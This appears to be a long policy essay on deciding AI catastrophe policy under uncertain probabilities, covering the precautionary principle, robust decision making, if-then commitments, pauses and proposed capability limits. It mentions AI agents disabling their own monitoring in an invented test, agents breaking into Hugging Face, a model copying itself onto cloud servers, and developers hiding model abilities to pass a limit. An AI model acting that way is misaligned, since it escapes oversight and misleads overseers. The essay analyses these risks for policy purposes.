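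By mid-November no court had ruled on the claims. But company lawyers will probably now advise executives to avoid giving probabilities, and the public would lose a useful source of information if executives followed that advice. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, also mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

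### What to say to the journalist

The scientist with the 10% estimate doesn't have to choose between silence and passing off her opinion as science. She can say which kind of statement she is making. Here is how that might sound, with invented figures:

| What she has | What she can say |
|---|---|
| A result that others can check | "In our test, the agents switched off their monitoring in 12 of 200 runs." |
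| An argument with untested steps | "I expect more capable agents to do this more often, because monitoring gets in the way of their tasks. Nobody has shown that yet." |
| A personal estimate | "I put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 10%. That is my judgement and not a research finding." |

Journalists may still quote only the last line, so the words "my judgement" need to be in the same sentence as the number or right next to it.

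She should also say who pays her, whether she owns shares in an AI company, and whether she has campaigned on the subject. Sceptics should do the same. A long public commitment to one side can matter as much as money, although disclosure forms rarely cover it.

Finally, she should say where her estimate falls among those of other experts. Broadcasters often show disagreement by inviting one guest from each side, which makes any dispute look evenly split. For human-caused climate change that would be false balance, because nearly all relevant scientists agree. AI experts are divided, but their estimates span a wide range rather than falling into two equal camps. A broadcaster with time for only one guest could still show such a range on screen, for example the 2022 tournament's 0.25% to 12% for extinction by AI, and ask the guest where they stand.

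## Does thin evidence justify precaution?

When a scientist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and makes clear that this is only her judgement, a minister still has to decide what to do. One answer is "better safe than sorry". Its formal versions are called the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules under which a serious possible harm may justify action before anyone has proved it. These rules range from ones that require very little of a government to ones that could forbid almost anything, so it matters which one people mean.

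### Three rules with one name

The mildest version of the precautionary principle only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. In the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This doesn't oblige anyone to act, and it doesn't cover measures that cost more than they are worth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of the mistake the rule is meant to prevent. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved it, and the proof came too late to prevent severe damage.

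A stronger version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew it up at the Wingspread conference in 1998. For AI, the burden would fall on the developer, as it did under Anthropic's 2025 policy. The developer only has to meet an agreed standard, which answers critics who say the rule would end all progress because nobody can prove that a technology is completely safe. Toxicologists, for instance, usually take a dose that seems acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by 100 to allow for what they don't know about humans. AI has no such agreed margin, and the burden of proof will mean little until someone defines what would satisfy it.

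The third version is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody knows them, but taken literally it would stop people from ever crossing a road. Its defenders therefore limit it to special cases.

### Small chances of enormous losses

The most familiar argument for acting on thin evidence uses expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If the harm is large enough, even a small probability can justify an expensive precaution. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for a similar idea: the bigger the possible damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. The hope is that the slogan could become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

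The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, one of the lower estimates. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is about 30 million lives, or 390,000 a year if spread evenly. The AI experts' estimate of 3% comes to about 3 million lives a year. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so even the superforecasters' estimate would justify an effort comparable to the fight against a major disease, provided that the effort reduced the risk.

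Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this kind of sum can let even a far-fetched story about extinction dictate policy, because some people also count everyone who might ever be born. If extinction would prevent ten thousand trillion future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it counts for as much as the certain death of ten million people today. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else.

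That is a good reason to keep astronomical numbers out of the calculation, but the comparison with malaria didn't use any. The probabilities in the AI debate also aren't tiny. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that in the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a relatively optimistic blogger who estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI and called that figure "insane" because it was so high. Even a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 gives each person alive an annual risk of about one in 7,400, which is above the British nuclear industry's limit of one in 10,000.

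A sceptic can answer, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that anybody can make up a figure of 1%. But a very low figure needs support too. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance that the worried side's estimate of 25% is about right should put the risk at 0.5% or more, because 2% of 25% is 0.5%. To estimate the risk at one in a million, the sceptic would have to be almost certain that the worried side is wrong, and the evidence is also too thin to justify that.

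### An argument that needs only 1%

The philosopher Richard Chappell tries to make the case with as few assumptions as possible in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. In slightly condensed form, it runs:

1. Nothing in principle prevents people from building artificial superintelligence, so it is only a matter of time. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it happens within five years.
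2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long. Even without a sudden jump in capabilities, people could gradually lose power over their own future.
3. Nobody should neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment, and a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade is enough to make the risk credible.
4. AI risk therefore calls for urgent research and precautionary measures.

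The 1% here is the chance that superintelligence arrives, and the chance of extinction could be much lower. If superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the overall chance of extinction would be 0.1%, which is still an expected loss of 8 million lives.

One reader objected to the first step, arguing that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any particular decade is far below 1%. People were already excited about thinking machines in the 1840s, when Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer, yet the first general-purpose digital computer came only in 1945. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen astonishing progress than in one picked at random. Another reader calculated that a 25% chance within a century is roughly 2.5% per decade, and that even a fifth of that for the coming decade is 0.5%. The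 first reader also believed that current AI has little to do with superintelligence, but a commenter replied that nobody should be nearly certain of that when other informed people disagree.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has made a more general objection. She calls it baseless to claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by this standard nobody could predict an invention without already knowing how to make it. His reply seems right, but Chappell's argument doesn't depend on it, because someone can agree with Hattiangadi that superintelligence isn't *likely* by 2030 and still give it a 1% chance.

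The argument's main limitation is that it requires so little. Chappell leaves open what form the precautions should take, and Paul Christiano did much the same in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. Henry reports him as saying that the risk was credible enough to prepare for, whether people put its probability at 5%, 50% or 90%. That is a strong reply to anyone who wants to ignore the subject, but a minister can't use it to decide whether to fund a laboratory or halt an industry.

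### Choosing by the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) set out to find the cases where maximin makes sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires four things:

- Nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
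- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

His everyday example is insurance. A family pays a premium that it can afford in order to avoid a loss that it couldn't bear.

A pause in frontier AI development meets the first condition fairly well. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a scale that runs from ordinary risk to complete Knightian uncertainty. A probability known to lie between 1.99% and 2% is close to ordinary risk, and one known only to lie between 1% and 99% is close to complete uncertainty. Most estimates in the 2022 tournament ranged from one in a million to 37%, which is a long way towards the uncertain end. The third condition also holds if extinction is possible. People disagree about whether the threat is realistic.

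The second condition is the hardest to meet, because people care a great deal about new medicines and higher incomes. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. His interpretation is persuasive for extinction, since no one would be left to benefit from the gains, but less so for a disaster that most people would survive.

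Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, raises a different objection, that Gardiner's conditions describe easy cases. Nearly every rule recommends a precaution that costs almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so such a case doesn't show what to do when the precaution is expensive or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's rule captures our intuitions even in the standard environmental cases. AI is not an easy case. If one country paused development, companies elsewhere might carry on, so the pause wouldn't guarantee the safe minimum that maximin is meant to secure.

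### What waiting is worth

Irreversibility provides a separate argument for precaution. If an action can't be undone, you will know more later, and you don't lose too much by waiting, then it can be right to wait even if acting now looks good on balance. The argument fits some AI decisions much better than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

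In an invented example, releasing a model brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Waiting a year for more tests reduces the gain to 90.

| Plan | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Release now | 45 |
| Wait, and the tests catch every dangerous model | 85.5 |
| Wait, and the tests catch half of the dangerous models | 60.5 |
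| Wait, and learn nothing | 35.5 |

Releasing the model now has a positive expected value, but waiting a year to test it is better if the tests would catch at least about a fifth of dangerous models. The delay has no benefit if nobody learns anything during that year.

Irving expects the basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. He concludes that people have to act despite the uncertainty, and calls for a pause in AI development now. His claim is a strong objection to waiting for experts to agree before regulating. But it also weakens the case for a pause, because if the disputes can't be settled, there is less to gain from stopping to study them. His two positions are consistent only if a pause would give researchers time they otherwise lack, or reduce the danger in some other way. Some disputes do get settled. Cotra notes that people once argued about whether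 anyone would connect AI agents to the internet.

The main objection to waiting is that it also does irreversible harm. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, each year of delay leads to 3 million more deaths. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, 800 million people would die. On these invented assumptions, a year's delay saves lives overall only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 3/800, or about 0.4 percentage points.

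Whether the delay is justified depends on how much it *reduces* the risk, which people often confuse with how high the risk is. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can reject the delay at once, because it can't reduce the risk by the 0.4 percentage points needed to justify it. An expert who puts the risk at 10% still has to explain what would happen during the year to make AI safer. Supporters of a pause can reply that doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, which would reduce the harm from the delay, though nobody knows by how much.

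### Can precaution forbid itself?

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions carry risks too. A ban on powerful models might leave hospitals without tools to defend against hackers, or delay a vaccine in the next pandemic. A rule that forbids any action with a possible catastrophic outcome would therefore forbid both developing powerful models and banning them. Critics add that weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio rule, escape this problem only by being trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

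According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Sunstein suspects that people miss this contradiction because of *loss aversion*, the tendency to hate losses more than they enjoy gains. They see the harm a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they would give up by restricting it. He also thinks they trust whatever is natural, although natural things such as tobacco can be harmful. He may well be right about many people. That gives them a reason to recheck how they weighed the harms and benefits, but it doesn't show that the restriction is wrong.

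Some defenders reply that a precautionary rule should apply only above a minimum level of evidence. Steel points out that this fails whenever the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm also reaches that level. Another defence is to judge a precaution only by the danger it is meant to prevent. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, even if antibiotics also encourage resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this too, because there is no good reason to leave resistance out of the decision.

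His own repair is a rule of *proportionality*, which has two parts. *Consistency* means that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution that the same version would also recommend against. *Efficiency* means that a government should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have a government first choose a safety target and then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that doesn't lead to a contradiction.

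Suppose the target is to avoid a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity:

| Standard of evidence | Ban on frontier AI | Mandatory outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| "It is possible" | Contradiction, since a ban could possibly lead to catastrophe too | Contradiction, for the same reason |
| "There is some scientific evidence" | Depends on the evidence that a ban would be dangerous | Passes, unless someone finds evidence that audits lead to catastrophe |

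Steel's rule answers the charge that precaution must forbid everything. It also holds both sides to the same standard of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If they produced evidence for this as good as the evidence that AI is dangerous, consistency would rule out the restriction. But the rule doesn't settle what counts as "some scientific evidence", and people could disagree about whether staged experiments in which models deceive people qualify. The government would also have to decide how much safety it wanted before comparing precautions by efficiency, because otherwise a cheap audit that finds nothing would beat an expensive one that works.

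Another dispute is over what to do by default. Englander argued against Narayanan and Kapoor that ignorance supports neither restrictions nor their absence. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* names one mistake, which is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody knows what AI will do. Concluding from the same ignorance that AI must be stopped is the opposite mistake. Most legal systems let people do whatever no law forbids, but that default rests on a view about freedom, not on evidence about AI.

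### Should policy wait for evidence?

Governments deciding whether to act on thin evidence face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for conclusive evidence, a danger may appear too quickly for them to respond. The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't recommend particular policies, but its first edition described two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments or companies can decide in advance which new evidence will trigger which safeguards, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

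Some writers would accept the risk of waiting. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that rules based on risk management can't prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, prof serious (2026), a chartered engineer used to working under strict regulations, accepts preventive rules where there is a credible technical basis for expecting a failure. He thinks rules against speculative harms can lock in mistaken assumptions, protect established companies and obstruct the experiments that would show where the risks are.

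Learning from harm works well when harms start small and repeat, as with scams, but not if the first serious incident is too severe to recover from. According to an article in Lawfare, regulators have long had to deal with risks they couldn't calculate, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, but the uncertainty about AI is greater.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demands for more evidence can be a way to delay regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research for this reason. The paper also argues that the available evidence about AI is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are easier to measure than others. A government that waits for strong evidence but leaves companies in control of producing it may wait a long time.

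The comparison with tobacco is limited because tobacco companies had good evidence that smoking was deadly and hid it, whereas much of the evidence about AI catastrophe may not exist. People can also ask for evidence in good faith. But Casper and colleagues' practical proposal doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They distinguish between rules that limit what developers may build and rules about process, such as a duty to assess risks and report incidents. Limits need a good deal of evidence to justify them, but a lack of evidence is itself a reason to adopt process rules, because they are meant to produce evidence.

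Bommasani and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite position but reach a similar conclusion in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in *Science*. They want evidence to guide policy, and they also want policy to speed up the production of evidence. Narayanan is a co-author, so he agrees on this with people who are far more worried about extinction than he is.

| Who | What a government should do |
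|---|---|
| Irving | Pause AI development now |
| Casper and colleagues | Require companies to register models, assess their risks, allow independent assessment and report incidents, and protect whistleblowers |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Encourage testing before release, require more openness about safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats |
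| Narayanan and Kapoor | Don't restrict AI development; adopt measures that help even if the risk is negligible, and respond faster to new evidence |
| prof serious | Build the technical capacity to spot harms early and step in quickly |
| Howell | Write rules for particular uses of AI, not for AI in general |

A government could follow most of the second, third and fifth rows at once. These measures cost far less than a pause, so they need less evidence. They could still do some damage, for example if small companies couldn't afford the paperwork, and Howell and prof serious would want to know who pays.

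Englander asked of the fourth row whether policies that have to help even when the risk is negligible shouldn't also have to help when it is high. An incident-reporting law easily meets the first requirement, but it meets the second only if the reports arrive before the catastrophe and someone has the power to act on them. If Irving is right about the timing, collecting evidence won't be enough by itself, and a government that relies on it should at least decide beforehand which findings would make it stop a release.

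## Which policies hold up when the probabilities are unknown?

A government can decide in advance which findings would make it stop the release of an AI model, without knowing how likely those findings are. In most official planning, officials instead rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the ones at the top, an approach known as "predict-then-act". Pandemic influenza headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020 but, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), the plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. Mengesha also notes that the approach ends in deadlock if officials can't agree on a forecast.

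In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed starting from the policies instead. Their method, *robust decision making*, works roughly like this:

1. List the policies under consideration and the unknown facts that could affect how they turn out.
2. Simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures that combine those facts differently, without deciding which futures are likely.
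3. Find out what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. Change the policy to cover those cases, often by adding a warning sign that would prompt a change of course, and test it again.

A water company, for example, might find that its plan fails only if rainfall drops by a tenth and the population also grows by a third. Its directors may still disagree about the climate, but they can now focus on whether both changes are likely to happen together. A second reservoir may also cover those cases at low cost.

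### A worked example

The losses below are invented, and the example uses only two futures instead of hundreds. "Triggers" means development goes ahead, but the government has decided in advance what evidence would make it impose restrictions.

| Policy | Loss if AI proves safe | Loss if AI proves dangerous | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Proceed with triggers | 5 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
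| Pause | 28 | 10 | 28 | 28 |

A government that follows the worst-case rule (maximin) would pause, because the pause's worst loss, 28, is smaller than any other policy's. *Regret* is the loss from a policy minus the loss from the best policy for the future that occurs. If AI proves dangerous, the pause is the best policy, with a loss of 10, so a government that chose triggers and lost 30 has a regret of 20. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would choose triggers.

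Neither rule uses a probability. If the probability of danger is $p$, the expected losses are

$$\text{proceed: } 100p, \qquad \text{triggers: } 5 + 25p, \qquad \text{pause: } 28 - 18p$$

Triggers have the lowest expected loss for any $p$ from about 7% to 53%, so a disagreement between an expert who puts $p$ at 10% and one who puts it at 50% doesn't affect what the government should do. The dispute between the sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 would affect it, because their medians of 0.12% and 20% fall on either side of 7%.

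If a pause led to a loss of only 15 when AI is safe, perhaps because existing models stay in use, its largest regret would fall to 15, and a government that minimises regret would switch from triggers to the pause. The range of probabilities in which triggers have the lowest expected loss would also shrink, to between 7% and 33%. The worst-case choice was already sensitive to small changes, since triggers would have beaten a pause with a loss of 31 instead of 28. A minister might learn more from a study of the losses from a pause than from another survey of p(doom).

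Under the regret rule, adding an option that the government would reject can change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose we add a permanent ban to the original table, with a loss of 40 if AI is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. The ban's largest regret is 40, so the government wouldn't choose it. But the smallest possible loss in the dangerous future is now 0, which raises the largest regret for triggers to 30. The government would then choose the pause, whose largest regret is 28. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has some influence over the result.

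### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should rely mainly on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Their proposals include better-defended computer systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt.

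Many of these measures would help in nearly every future. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack benefits whether the attacker is an AI agent or a human. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. OpenAI argues for investing in defence because dangerous capabilities won't stay inside a few laboratories, as other developers' models, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. On that view, restrictions mainly delay the spread of those capabilities. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, speaks of a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders.

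But resilience only helps if people survive to recover. It can reduce the damage from a wave of ransomware, but would do very little against a system that people could no longer stop and that could kill most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that future far-fetched. They may be right, but a government that relies on resilience alone is betting that its probability is low, and robust policies are supposed to avoid such bets. This is no reason to spend less on resilience, which is compatible with all three policies in the table.

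### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a particular measure if a particular danger sign appears. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and companies' capability thresholds are the best-known examples. Mengesha and colleagues find the idea attractive because it uses tests as tripwires instead of forecasts. People who disagree about the future can agree to the same commitment, because a sceptic who thinks the danger sign will never appear expects never to have to carry out the measure.

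The commitment does no good if nobody notices the sign in time. In the worked example, the loss of 30 could represent a 78% chance that the government sees the sign and acts early enough, with a loss of 10, and a 22% chance that it doesn't, with the full loss of 100. If the chance of acting in time were only 50%, the average loss would be 55. Triggers would then have a largest regret of 45, compared with 28 for the pause, and would have the lowest expected loss only if the probability of danger was between 10% and 34%.

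Nobody knows the real chance, and the evidence is mixed. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and the companies hold much of the relevant information. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups told the US Senate that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". Their letter doesn't identify a hidden incident, but outsiders couldn't be expected to. But OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The warning sign it responded to was the break-in itself, so the pause came after another company had been harmed.

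Companies may also continue development after seeing the warning sign. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' published thresholds differ, that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one, and that Anthropic's policy now makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking verifiable measures.

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that vague thresholds make this worse. In these games, players pay into a shared fund, and everyone suffers a loss if the fund falls short of a threshold. Mengesha cites results in which contributions collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. He attributes this to each player's doubt that the others will pay. Another reason may be that a payment can do less to reduce the risk when the threshold is unknown. Suppose ten players need to raise 150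 and nine have paid 15 each. If the tenth knows the threshold, paying the last 15 prevents a certain loss. If the threshold could equally well be anywhere from 100 to 200, the same 15 reduces the chance of a loss by only 15 percentage points, so keeping the money is much more tempting. An AI company that wonders whether its restraint would make any difference is in a similar position.

Mengesha proposes a public registry to reduce doubt about what others will do. A public authority would write a set of crisis scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act and what they would do. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger occurred and they did nothing. The registry wouldn't help anyone spot a danger the scenarios missed.

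### Preparing for the crisis itself

Mengesha and colleagues (August 2026) ask what a government would need to be able to do if prevention failed. For example, an unreleased model might copy itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can work out today who would detect this, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to order a shutdown, all without estimating how likely the escape is.

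The UK's official risk assessment can easily miss such cases because, according to the paper, it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 per year. Mengesha and colleagues instead collected scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each group they varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. They did this to keep one kind of danger from dominating the list, as terrorism did in an American set of planning scenarios, where it was the subject of 12 out of 15.

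They then rated government capabilities against each scenario. A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. They asked whether each capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects. Finally, they compared how the capabilities ranked under five decision rules. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without backfiring, and another counts only the most severe scenarios in which it helps and has no substitute.

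Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models qualified in 32%.

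The ratings also suggest that partial preparation may help little. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90% chance of getting each of 12 independent capabilities right, its chance of getting all 12 right would be about 28%. The raters also thought that officials could improvise only one of the 13 during a crisis.

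These findings are very preliminary. The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities it intended to cover, rated each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. Leaving out probabilities also doesn't make the method neutral. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that if every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios determines what matters. Their cheapest recommendation, that governments name a lead institution now for each type of AI crisis, doesn't depend on the scores. They recommend this because officials built the response networks for the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 while those crises were already under way. Such preparation can do little about a catastrophe that is over before officials can meet.

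### Pausing now

Irving's 50% estimate does not by itself make a strong case for an immediate pause. At $p$ = 50%, the expected losses in the worked example are nearly equal, at 17.5 for triggers and 19 for a pause. His stronger argument is that the basic disputes won't be settled before it is too late, which would make triggers less likely to work. If the government would act in time in only half of the dangerous cases, the expected loss from triggers would rise to 30, while the loss from a pause would stay at 19.

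Some of the people who would have to stop work are sympathetic. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate stop, but their request suggests they doubt that companies can slow down without the government.

The case for a pause depends heavily on who takes part. The example assumes that a pause limits the loss to 10 if AI is dangerous. If developers in other countries carried on and the loss was 40, triggers would be better in both futures, and no estimate of p(doom) could justify the pause. Irving's supporters therefore need to show that other countries would join and that inspectors could catch cheats. If they can, the remaining argument is mostly about what would be lost by pausing.

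### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something between a pause and existing company policies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

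Their suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, and $N$ is the number of pieces. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores.

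This is an if-then commitment with an unusually general condition. Unlike a threshold for biological weapons, a limit on overall ability could also guard against dangers that nobody has listed. It also gives companies a shared number to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for tracking progress. One commenter he quotes prefers it to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

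Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The measure covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for good answers, to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. A limit on pretraining would encourage them to do more of this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

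A company could also game the limit by making its model look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would spot that at once, but a milder version might be harder to catch. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to a word that makes up 1% of the text. Its perplexity worsens to about 11.2, although it has lost hardly any useful ability. Larsen and colleagues think outside auditors would have to examine the training methods and data, and try to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

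Larsen and colleagues also worry about an *overhang*, the progress that builds up unused while a limit holds. Researchers would keep finding better training methods, and a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They still support the proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think an overhang does net harm only if the later rush outweighs the time gained, and that companies can improve an imperfect standard once they have one. That seems right, but they also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the limit might not do much to slow the most dangerous kind of progress.

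Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Companies could agree on the monitoring principle without agreeing on p(doom), but someone has to turn it into a number, and people who expect catastrophe will want a much stricter limit than people who don't.

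### What the SAFE AI Act would allow

A law could create the missing enforcer. The SAFE AI Act, from US Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. As of 4 December 2026, it was still a discussion draft. Two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, have the same basic structure, but only MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

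The draft fits robust decision making fairly well, because Congress could create these powers now and leave the regulator to decide how strictly to use them as evidence arrives. Evaluators inside the companies might also see warning signs that outsiders miss. But most of the measures would not start until 18 months after the act passed. Even if Congress passed it in the first half of 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028, and until then the government would have to rely on whatever other powers it had.
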